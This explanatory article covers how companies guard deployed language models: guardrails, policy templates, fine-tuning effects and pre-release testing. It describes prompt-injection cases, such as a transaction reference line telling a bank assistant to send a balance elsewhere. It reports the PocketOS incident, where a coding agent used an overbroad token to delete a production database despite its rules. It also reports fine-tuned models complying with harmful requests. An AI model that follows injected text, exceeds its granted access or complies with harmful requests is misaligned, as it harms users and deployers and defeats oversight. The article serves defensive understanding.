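# Enterprise AI safety tools: how companies monitor and align the AI systems they deploy

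## What companies deploy and what safety tools are meant to prevent

Enterprise AI safety tools are software that companies put around language models to control how they behave at work. A bank that lets a model talk to its customers needs correct answers that don't reveal other people's account details, and some assurance that the model cannot move money without permission. Some tools screen the messages going into and out of the model. Others restrict the software a model can operate, test the system before launch, or record what happened and who approved it. Companies buy these tools from security vendors, rent them from cloud providers, or assemble them from free components.

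### Models, applications and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, billions of numbers set by training, which don't include a particular bank's current fees or a customer's balance. An application is the product people use, which combines the model with the instructions, data and software that a company adds to it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the application to use. For example, Bank of America is the deployer of EricaAssist, an agent that works alongside its customer service staff. The payments news site PYMNTS described this arrangement in *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026).

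A safe model does not guarantee a safe application. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's guide for corporate buyers, treats the whole business system as the thing to assess, including its prompts, data sources, tools and accountable owner. Replacing the model can change the quality of the answers without changing the application's purpose.

Deployers get models in two main ways. Many use a model that runs on the developer's servers, sending it text and receiving its output. Others download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it on machines they control. This keeps customer data in-house and lets the deployer train the model further. A fully open-source release also includes the training code, and the training data or a detailed description of it, under a licence that permits reuse. People often call open-weight models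 "open source", but outsiders can't find out what data a model was trained on from its parameters alone.

Whichever model the deployer picks, the application adds other text to each user's message. First comes the system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions such as "answer questions about accounts and fees; do not give investment advice". Many applications then perform retrieval, which means searching the company's documents for relevant passages and adding them to the text, so that the model can answer from the current fee schedule, for example. The model receives all of this as one long piece of text.

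An agent is a system in which a model takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. The model generates a structured request, known as a tool call, to do something such as look up an account or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the best current agents as reliably executing long sequences of tool calls and keeping memory from one session to the next. It puts misaligned actions first among the new security risks.

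### What can go wrong

Companies worry about a fairly stable set of failures. The application may give a harmful or false answer. It may reveal data to someone who should not have it, or serve requests outside its purpose, such as when a bank's assistant recommends shares. A document or web page may contain instructions that the model follows. An agent may also take an action that nobody authorised.

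*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents a chatbot's false answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model. But a deployer can check for this kind of error, because the correct policy was on the company's own site.

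Giving an AI system sources does not prevent false answers either. In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that none of the sources cited in the summaries contained those links.

There is a clearer recent case of unauthorised action. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to April 2026, when an agent wiped the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system. When it hit a problem with credentials, it used an access token stored on the user's machine to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume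 turned out to hold the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that a 30-hour outage followed.

Computing quotes one of the agent's written rules, which barred destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, but the rule is hard to read as permitting it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab attributes the failure to the agent's access. Its token carried the widest permissions Railway offers, when a narrower one would have been enough. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface, and it recovered the data. PocketOS's founder blamed Railway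 more than the coding tool. Both companies have an interest in who gets blamed, but they agree that a narrower token or a delayed deletion would have contained the damage, whatever text the model generated.

Data leaks can come from a fault in the safety control itself. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let its workplace assistant, Copilot Chat, summarise emails labelled confidential. Customers had set up rules to keep the assistant away from those emails (TechRadar, *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*). Microsoft replied that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see (Turner, *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*). If so, the bug was less serious than a leak to strangers, but the rule that customers relied on still failed.

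Hidden instructions can work because an application joins its own instructions to untrusted material in a single prompt, and exploiting this is called prompt injection. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by passing commands and data through separate channels. Language models have no separate channel, which is why the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never go away completely, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Businesses already use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, written to make a visitor's assistant remember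 the company as a trusted source.

### Three places to intervene

A deployer can try to change the model, check it from outside, or control and record its use.

Alignment by training means adjusting a model's parameters so that it tends to behave as people intend. Developers do most of this before release, and companies that deploy the model can train it further on their own examples. A system prompt is meant to have the same effect without changing the parameters. Both methods make bad behaviour less likely but can't rule it out. The PocketOS agent, for example, misbehaved despite its written rules.

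A guardrail is any check outside the main model that can block, change or escalate an input, an output or an action. It may be a few lines of code that reject refunds above a limit, or a second model, called a guard model, that classifies text as allowed or not allowed. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from a body that sets standards for testing security software, lists points where guardrails can sit: user prompts, retrieved content, model outputs, tool calls, writes to memory and messages between agents.

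Governance covers who approved a system, for what purpose, on what evidence, and who is accountable for it. Test suites and logs supply much of that evidence, but neither blocks anything by itself. Vendors use the term "AI governance" loosely. Frontier lists at least four different jobs sold under that name, including running a company's AI programme and detecting attacks. A buyer who needs one of these jobs done can easily end up with a product that does another.

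### One request through a bank's assistant

An imaginary bank has an assistant in its mobile app. The bank's policy, a written statement of what the assistant may and may not do, allows it to answer questions about accounts and fees but forbids investment advice. The assistant has one tool that reads the customer's recent transactions and another that can refund one overdraft fee per customer per year, up to $40. It has no tool for transferring money.

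Real banks make a similar distinction between reading and acting, at least for other companies' agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all stated within one week that outside agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised services can still read balances.

Before any customer sees the imaginary assistant, the bank enters it in a governance platform, software that keeps an inventory of the company's AI systems with their risk assessments, approvals and audit evidence. A test suite sends the assistant several hundred sample requests, including attempts to get investment advice from it, and a named manager approves the launch based on the results.

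A customer asks the assistant to refund a $35 overdraft fee from Tuesday. An input guardrail checks the message for abuse, manipulation and topics outside the policy, finds none, and lets it through. The application retrieves the bank's page on fees, calls the first tool to fetch the customer's transactions, and adds both to the prompt.

One of those transactions is a one-cent payment from a stranger, and its reference line contains an instruction to send the account balance elsewhere. A guardrail on retrieved content should catch that line before the model processes it. If the guardrail misses it, the model may still disregard the instruction because of its training. If that fails too, the model cannot make the transfer because it has no tool for doing so.

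The model then generates a tool call for the refund. A permission check runs in ordinary code, so the model's wording can't influence it. The code confirms that the account belongs to the logged-in customer, that $35 is under the limit, and that this is the customer's first refund this year. A $60 request would go to a member of staff. After the refund goes through, the model drafts a reply, and an output guardrail compares the draft with the fee page and checks it for anyone else's personal data. This kind of check might have caught the Air Canada answer.

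Throughout the interaction, the application saves a trace, a record of the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs in order. The next day, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output or conduct) scores a sample of traces, and staff read the low-scoring ones. If they find that the assistant has been misquoting the fee page, the incident goes into the governance platform, and someone has to decide whether to rewrite the system prompt, retrain the model or withdraw the assistant.

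### Who makes the tools

The market for these products is crowded. The Agent Security Index, an online catalogue, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026. They comprised:

- 23 platforms that discover a company's agents and enforce policy while they run
- 17 guardrail products
- 17 gateways and scanners for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools
- 16 products for testing by deliberate attack
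- 16 that manage agents' identities and permissions
- 13 for logging and audit

The tools come from a mix of makers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell guardrails as cloud services, while Meta and Nvidia publish open-source ones, Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails. Established security firms have entered the market through acquisitions. Check Point now owns Lakera, and F5 owns CalypsoAI. Of the 102 tools, 28 have been through an acquisition or belong to a parent company. Other firms package free components. Red Hat, for example, combines the open-source attack scanner garak with NeMo Guardrails in its platform.

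That catalogue doesn't include governance platforms. On 9 November 2026, Frontier listed 46 vendor families and offers in that field, including IBM, ServiceNow, OneTrust and Credo AI. The two lists overlap, so adding their counts would overstate the total.

Among the catalogue's 42 open-source tools, development of LLM Guard stopped in July 2026 and Vigil has had no new code since January 2024. The catalogue's editors check entries against vendors' own websites, and every guardrail entry carries the note "Lab: pending". In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities. The most common request among the 110 responses was for better safety evaluations, because respondents did not trust the existing benchmarks.

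### Counting errors

Four rates describe how well a check works. In this invented example, customers send the bank's assistant 10,000 messages in a week, 100 of which violate the policy, and the input guardrail sorts them as follows.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violates the policy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

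The detection rate is the share of violating messages the check catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it lets through, 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it blocks, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that violates the policy, here 1%.

These look like respectable figures for a guardrail, yet 198 of the 288 blocked messages came from customers who had done nothing wrong. Only 31% of the blocks were correct. Writing *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

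*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When violations are rare, the result of this formula depends mostly on the base rate. The same guardrail is right in about 98% of its blocks on a test set where half the messages violate the policy, but in only about 4% when one message in a thousand does. A vendor can therefore honestly report 98% for a product that is right in about 4% of its blocks when a bank uses it.

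It also matters whether an error rate counts messages or customers. With a 2% false-positive rate per message, a legitimate customer who sends ten messages has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because a customer whose phrasing trips the check once will probably trip it again, so the wrongful blocks affect fewer customers but affect each of them more often.

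Misses are harder to count than false alarms. The bank can have staff read all 288 blocked messages to learn which were false alarms. But the 10 misses are among the 9,712 messages that went through, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about one miss on average.

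## Turning a company's policy into model behaviour

The imaginary bank's rule against investment advice fits in one sentence, but it doesn't settle every case. If a customer asks what an index fund is, or whether the bank's savings rate beats inflation, two people who both support the rule could easily disagree about whether the assistant should answer. Before the bank can train a model on the rule or test one against it, somebody has to write down which replies break the rule and what the assistant should do instead.

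### Writing the rule down

IBM Research released a format for this in August 2026. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe an open-source template that a company fills in for each kind of request it worries about. The files use YAML, a plain-text notation made of labelled lines and indented lists. Older policy languages for software decide whether a given user may open a given record, whereas IBM's template covers what a model's reply may contain. In that template, the bank's rule might look like this:

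```yaml
risk_group: investment_advice
risk_group_id: 1
description: Requests for investment advice in the bank's mobile app
policy_version: v1.0
risks:
- risk: personal_recommendation
  risk_id: 1.1
  description: Customer asks which investments to buy, hold or sell
  reason_denial: INVESTMENT_ADVICE
  short_reply_type: POLITE_REDIRECT
  exception: INVESTMENT_ADVICE_EXCEPTION
  policy:
    reply_cannot_contain:
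    - A recommendation to buy, hold or sell any investment
    - A prediction of an investment's price or return
    - A claim that a product suits this customer
    reply_may_contain:
    - A polite explanation that the assistant cannot advise
    - General definitions of financial terms
    - The bank's published fees for investment accounts
    - Contact details for the bank's human advisers
```

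Each file covers one risk group, a set of related risks listed under `risks`. This file lists only one risk, but the bank could add another, numbered 1.2, for tax advice. Each risk has a name, a number and a description of the requests it covers. The `reason_denial` code records why the assistant declines.

The reply type determines how the system responds. `POLITE_REDIRECT` points the customer to another topic or resource. IBM's other standard types are an explicit refusal, a factual answer, a factual answer with a disclaimer, an answer to only the safe parts, a transfer to a human, and a normal answer that the system logs for review.

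The `exception` field is modelled on exceptions in ordinary programming, where failing code raises a named error and other code handles it. The bank's application might respond to `INVESTMENT_ADVICE_EXCEPTION` by opening a ticket for the compliance team. Another agent that had called the assistant could receive the same code and change what it does next. Baracaldo and colleagues leave the details of this mechanism to a later paper.

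IBM calls the entries under `reply_cannot_contain` hard constraints, but they are free-text statements that a person or a model has to interpret. For example, the bank's lawyers would probably consider "many customers your age choose our balanced fund" a recommendation, but a guard model might not. The `reply_may_contain` list helps by specifying what a reply is allowed to include, and IBM's tools also use it to generate model answers.

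The version field exists because auditors want to know which rule applied at a given time. IBM Research needed version records for its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. However, the paper defines `policy_version` as the version of the template. Under that definition, a bank that rewrote its rule on the same template would leave the field unchanged and have to track the revision elsewhere. IBM's team, for example, kept its drafts in numbered folders.

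The paper's alcohol example shows why companies can't leave all this to the model's developer. IBM's sample policy for a tourism application in a place where adults may drink has the model refuse requests about minors obtaining beer but allows information on the legal drinking age. Another sample, for a place that prohibits alcohol, bars any information about alcoholic drinks, including recipes, and has the model suggest non-alcoholic alternatives. A developer training one model for both markets can't know which rule a deployer needs.

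### Lawyers and engineers try the format

Baracaldo and colleagues tested in two small trials whether specialists could use the template. In the first, they gave experienced legal, cybersecurity and AI staff 102 ready-made policies, some flawed or overlapping. Five people debated and edited the policies, and a sixth, who had real authority in the organisation, decided which ones to approve. The group merged duplicates and regrouped risks, and the approver rejected some policies because the risk did not need mitigating in that setting, which left 80.

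In the second trial, three other legal experts wrote one policy from scratch. They understood the format easily but copied the file into Word to track changes. The lawyers in the larger trial had also preferred meetings and Slack messages to git, where IBM kept the files.

Both groups largely ignored the version, exception and reply-type fields. IBM says software developers can fill these in later. That seems too relaxed for the reply type, because a developer who chooses whether an assistant refuses, redirects or hands a customer to a human is setting the bank's policy on how to treat people.

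The trials had nine participants, who worked with IBM's own researchers, so the results can show that the format is usable but not much more. The trials didn't measure whether two teams would write the same policy for the same risk, or whether a clearer file made a model behave better.

The duplicates in the first trial prompted IBM to write scripts that compare policies on similar topics. The scripts flag pairs where one policy permits what the other forbids, or where the reply types differ, and an expert then has to check them. Two policies can also apply to the same message without contradicting each other. A customer of the imaginary bank might write, "Refund my $35 fee and tell me which of your funds to put it in." The fee policy applies to the first request and the investment policy to the second. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) points out that earlier studies generated test questions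 from one policy at a time, although real requests follow the user's goals. Such tests overestimate how well a chatbot complies. IBM's template allows a partial answer as a reply type, but it has no field for which policy takes priority when two apply.

### From the policy to training examples

A finished policy can go straight into a system prompt, or into a guard model that accepts written criteria, such as IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. To change the model itself, the bank needs examples of requests paired with correct replies. Public datasets rarely contain such examples. Baracaldo and colleagues mention that it's hard to find ready-made data on competitors that match a company's policy.

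IBM's pipeline therefore generates the examples. The bank supplies its policy, a few sample requests and the number of examples it wants. A language model (Mixtral 8x7B in IBM's sample configuration) receives a prompt built from the policy and writes requests meant to draw out a forbidden reply, such as "I've inherited $20,000, so which of your funds would you pick in my place?" The software removes near-duplicates, then keeps only the requests that Granite Guardian classifies as unsafe under the policy. Next, the language model writes a reply to each remaining request, guided by the list of permitted content. Granite Guardian checks the replies too, and the pipeline drops any that break the policy. The process repeats, with a new random selection of sample requests each time, until it has produced enough request-reply pairs.

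The filters are needed because a model asked for "unsafe" requests will produce whatever it was trained to treat as unsafe, which may have little to do with the bank's policy. It also tends to write requests that are too mild to be useful as tests. For some risks, the open models that IBM used could not easily write malicious requests, so the team had to give them more samples to imitate. Many models' licences also forbid using their output to train other models, which limits the choice of generator.

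IBM's team noticed that the pipeline's filter removed harmless requests that resembled malicious ones. That is correct for a collection of attacks, but if a bank trained a model only on the resulting pairs, every mention of investing in the training data would be followed by a polite refusal. The model might then refuse to state the annual fee on an investment account. A careful deployer would add its own harmless requests of this kind, with full and helpful replies.

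Granite Guardian's errors also affect the training replies. If it wrongly accepts a disguised recommendation, others like it will remain in those replies. A bank that then uses Granite Guardian to score the trained model would miss the mistake again.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Companies more often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is cheaper. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

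Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns. The model then computes with

*W* + *BA*

instead of *W*. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. When *m* and *n* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the thin matrices contain 131,072 numbers between them, against 16.8 million in *W*, or about 0.8%. Large gains on a task typically need training on less than 1% of a model's parameters, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

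Because an adapter is a separate file, a deployer can keep several for one base model and load the one it needs. Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues released five adapters for IBM's open-weight model Granite 3.2 8B with their 2025 paper, *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One flags questions that the retrieved documents cannot answer, and another scores each sentence of a reply for the risk that the documents don't support it. A third rewrites follow-up questions so that they make sense on their own, which helps the application search its documents. On questions that depended on earlier conversation, the rewriting adapter raised the share of relevant passages among the top 20 search results from 44% to 66%.

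These adapters work only with the base model they were trained for, so the bank has to train and test them again when it moves to a newer model.

Adapters can teach a narrow skill, but it is less clear whether they make a model follow a company's policy. Baracaldo and colleagues trained adapters on their synthetic data and describe the training as successful, but they give no figures for how often the models broke the policy before or after.

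### NVIDIA's recipe for open models

NVIDIA has published before-and-after scores, but they measure general safety, not compliance with a particular company's rules. *Safeguard Agentic AI Systems with the NVIDIA Safety Recipe* describes a procedure for companies that want to deploy an open-weight model. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the code repository to May 2025.

The company first measures the model's content safety with test prompts and judge models, and its resistance to attack with the scanner garak. It then trains the model further, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and continuing with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and the training process rewards the better ones. The replies in the safety data come from the model being trained or from a closely related one. NVIDIA calls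 this on-policy training ("policy" here is a technical term for the model's own behaviour) and credits it with preventing any measurable loss of accuracy. After training, the company repeats the safety tests and checks accuracy on its own tasks. If the results meet its thresholds, it deploys the model with guardrails around it.

In NVIDIA's tests, content safety rose from 88% to 94%. If that score is the share of safe replies, unsafe replies fell by half, from 12% to 6%. Product security, NVIDIA's term for resistance to manipulative prompts, rose from 56% to 63%.

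NVIDIA ran these tests itself and does not name the model. It tested content safety on its own Nemotron dataset, with its own guard model as the judge, and on an outside benchmark, WildGuardTest, with that benchmark's judge. The security score is the share of garak's probes, or groups of attack prompts, on which the model performs above average. A model could score 63% and still fail against a large share of the attacks in any single probe, provided that other models did worse. The rise from 56% to 63% therefore means that the model improved relative to others, but a bank can't use it to estimate how many attacks on its assistant would succeed.

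The training data cover topics such as violence, sexual content and harassment. A deployer could use the same procedure with its own policy examples, but could not use NVIDIA's scores to predict how well the model would learn them.

### How fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training

A deployer that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work can unintentionally undo some of the developer's safety training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent measurement of this effect in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models using five harmless datasets, gave each version 288 harmful requests, and had two judge models label the answers.

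In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of them. After adapter training on general instructions and answers, or on coding requests, it complied with 34% to 59%. After full fine-tuning on the same datasets, it complied with 54% to 84%. When asked how to rob a bank, the original model refused, but a version fine-tuned on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions, began its answer with "1. Plan the heist".

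The type of training data made a large difference. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its adapter runs on the seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, but the maths problems raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Eiras and colleagues had already found in 2025 that instruction-style and task-style data affect safety differently. A bank that trains its assistant on past customer-service conversations would be using data much more like Alpaca than like exam questions.

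Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Otherwise identical runs differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A bank that tests an adapter and then retrains it on the same data can't assume the earlier result still holds.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, which they fitted on each original model and applied unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But at the last point before the answer begins, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened. The requests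 that a model went on to comply with had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

This fits one of the explanations summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model on how to begin an answer, so it could easily overwrite a habit of beginning with a refusal. Other explanations it summarises are that safety depends on a small part of the parameters, and that a model reverts towards its original training because that training used so much more data. Cao and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, and the shift before the answer might produce the weaker refusals or merely accompany them.

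Some studies find less damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, fine-tuned four small models and tracked them over five passes through the training data. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes and then fell back. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was worse on average.

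They also found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and that Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be measurement errors caused by incoherent replies. This can't explain the results of Cao and colleagues, whose judges had a separate label for incoherent text.

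### Reducing the loss

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is the easiest thing to change. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate made the loss of safety much larger in all three models and on most of the tasks. It also generally gave better accuracy, so a team that tunes for accuracy alone will tend to choose the more damaging setting. Even at the low rate, Mistral-7B, which was already the least safe of the three, became substantially less safe.

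Another common remedy is to mix examples of safe refusals into the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that adding them at random gave erratic results and left some combinations of model, task and dataset less safe than adding none. Refusals to requests the model had previously answered unsafely worked better than refusals to requests it already refused, because they taught it something it didn't already do.

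Their method turns this into a score. For a harmful request *x*, the software compares the reference refusal from a safety dataset with the reply the model gives by itself:

score(*x*) = *R*(*x*, reference refusal) − *R*(*x*, the model's own reply)

Here *R* measures how much closer the model's internal numbers are to those of typical refusals than to those of typical harmful answers, averaged over all the model's layers. A high score means the model falls well short of the reference on that request, and the method picks the highest-scoring requests first. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, attacks on Llama3-8B succeeded 59.23% of the time with randomly chosen examples and 13.70% of the time with selected ones, averaged over the seven tasks.

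Other methods restrict the training itself. SaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, is designed to preserve the model's internal response to safety-related prompts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with harmless data in which a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% with a standard adapter and to 99% with SaLoRA, so here too harmless fine-tuning did no damage. When 5% of the training data consisted of explicit harmful answers, however, attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time with the standard adapter and 84% to 88% of the time with SaLoRA. A bank that trains on customer conversations therefore has to clean them first, because a method like this gives little protection against harmful data.

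Restrictions can also make the task harder to learn. *LSSF* (2026) attributes some loss of task performance to Lisa, a method that keeps the parameters near their earlier values during training. *LSSF* proposes restoring safety after fine-tuning instead.

Whatever the method, the deployer has to measure refusals again after every training run. Cao and colleagues suggest also applying the original model's probe just before the answer begins, which requires no generated answers and no judge. The probe ranked the fine-tuned versions of a given model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. It doesn't give a compliance rate, and a reading that indicates a problem in one model may be harmless in another. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it can't be used on most models that a deployer can reach only through a developer's servers.

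### Choosing between a prompt, an adapter and full fine-tuning

The bank could use any of these methods to implement its investment policy. Neither IBM nor NVIDIA compares them on the same policy, so the reliability row below is based on separate pieces of evidence.

| | System prompt | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time to write and test it, plus extra text to process on every request | Training examples and a modest training run | The same examples, far more memory, and a complete copy of the model to store |
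| Undoing it | Edit the text | Unload the adapter | Go back to a saved copy of the earlier model |
| Reliability | Other text in the prompt can override it | Doesn't depend on the prompt, but can weaken other refusals | As for an adapter, with larger losses of refusal in direct comparisons |

A system prompt is the obvious place to start, because staff can change it in minutes and it works with models whose parameters the bank can't modify. But it is vulnerable to prompt injection, and a model can fail to follow it even without an attack, as the PocketOS agent did with its written rules.

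Training an adapter takes little computing power. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained all of their adapters on a single rented graphics processor. Most of the expense comes from producing good examples and testing the result. An adapter is also easy to remove. Removing it restores the base model exactly, but the bank loses whatever else the model learned through the adapter.

Full fine-tuning is hard to justify for a single policy. In the two models where Cao and colleagues tried both methods, it weakened refusals more than adapters did, and every change to the policy would require another large training run. Full fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that has to reshape a model extensively for other reasons and has the resources to redo the safety work, as in NVIDIA's recipe.

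The imaginary bank should write the policy into the system prompt, measure how often the assistant breaks it, and train an adapter only if the failures persist. It should still use ordinary code to enforce any limit that the assistant must never exceed, such as the $40 cap on refunds.

### asago and the steps in between

Most companies start with long policy documents written by legal and compliance staff, often with references to laws such as the EU AI Act. Before a new agent goes live, someone has to read these documents, identify the risks and decide which apply to the agent. Engineers then build tests, interpret the results, add guardrails and test again. Red Hat says this process is slow and leaves a disconnected record, which makes it hard for an auditor to see what anyone did.

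Red Hat launched asago (AI Safety And Governance Orchestration) on 4 August 2026 to automate the process of turning a company's policy into guardrails. Its partners include IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute. Red Hat plans for the software to read a company's policy documents, map them to known risks, and generate and run tests for the particular agent. It will then recommend guardrails based on the tests the agent fails and produce the configuration files that put them into operation. Each active guardrail should be traceable to the policy clause that justifies it.

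asago's mapping relies on the IBM Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. IBM already has related open-source software. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a description of an AI application, estimates its risks and links them to possible mitigations. asago would also cover testing and deployment.

Much less than that exists so far. At launch, Red Hat said the project was in its "formation phase". Developers could try the policy mapper, which covers the first step, and MiDojo, a tool for testing agents against instructions hidden in the data they read. Red Hat (2026) built MiDojo to test a whole agent, including its tools and data, in the environment where it runs. The parts that would recommend and deploy guardrails were still only planned.

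*Policy driven agentic red teaming*, a poster by Azmat, Pandraju and colleagues at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a Red Hat prototype that turns a policy into tests. The software extracted 27 risks from a single policy document for a customer-service agent and converted them into 31 attack scenarios that existing testing tools could run. Those counts don't show whether a compliance lawyer would have found the same 27 risks in the document. If the software overlooked a clause, no test or guardrail would cover it.

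Red Hat also expects asago to cut deployment from months to days, but most of the software hasn't been written yet. Companies spend some of those months arguing about which risks matter and what the rules should be, as IBM's participants did over their 102 policies, and a policy mapper can't settle those arguments.

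## Testing an application before release and after changes

The imaginary bank now has an assistant with its investment policy in the system prompt. The bank has to measure how often the assistant breaks that policy, both before customers use it and after any change to the prompt, the model or the documents the assistant searches.

### The parts of a test run

A test run starts with a set of requests. The bank's set would include requests for a recommendation, some open and some indirect, and harmless questions about investment accounts, which the assistant should answer. A program sends each request to the assistant and saves the reply. A grader, which can be a few lines of code, a judge model or a member of staff, marks each reply as a pass or a fail. The score is the share of replies that pass, and the bank releases the assistant only if the score reaches a threshold.

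The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends at least 30 to 50 test requests for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the stakes are high. It also suggests starting with a small sample, because a very poor score sometimes comes from a faulty grader.

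IMDA wants deployers to set the threshold before they test, so that they don't choose one to fit the results. A deployer may revise the threshold afterwards if it documents the evidence for doing so. If there is no obvious number to use, it can require the application to do at least as well as the previous version, the underlying model or the staff who used to do the work. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures.

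Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines both kinds of threshold. It offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of replies to be safe, so an application tested on all of them could pass with 80 unsafe replies. It doesn't require 100% because most users are not attackers and no application can resist every attack. But a single failure in a high-stakes area, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score. The bank might require a 98% pass rate on its investment policy and tolerate no case of the assistant revealing another customer's data.

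### Scanning with garak

garak is a free, open-source scanner that looks for common weaknesses in language models and the applications built on them. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to cause a particular kind of failure. A component called a generator connects garak to the system under test, which can be a bare model or a complete application with its guardrails and tools. A detector then checks each reply for the failure that the probe was trying to cause.

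To scan its assistant, the bank would give garak the address of the assistant's programming interface, choose some probes, such as those for data leakage, and start the run from a command line. garak sends each prompt five times by default, because a model can reply differently each time. It saves every prompt, reply and grade, and keeps a separate log of the failures for staff to read.

The failure rate over all replies can understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If every prompt produces one bad reply in five tries, the failure rate is only 20%, but an attacker who tries each prompt five times will succeed with every one. garak's *Reporting* explains that the scanner therefore also gives the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

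garak also grades the system against a reference set of recent models from several providers, as garak's *Calibration* explains. NVIDIA's security score for its safety recipe was a relative grade of this kind. Asked whether the results have scientific validity, garak's *FAQ* answers "No", because scores from different probes have no common scale. The bank can follow one probe from version to version, but an average over all the probes would mean very little. None of the standard probes contains the bank's rule on investment advice either, so the bank would have to write its own probe or test the rule separately.

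### Longer conversations with Petri and Inspect

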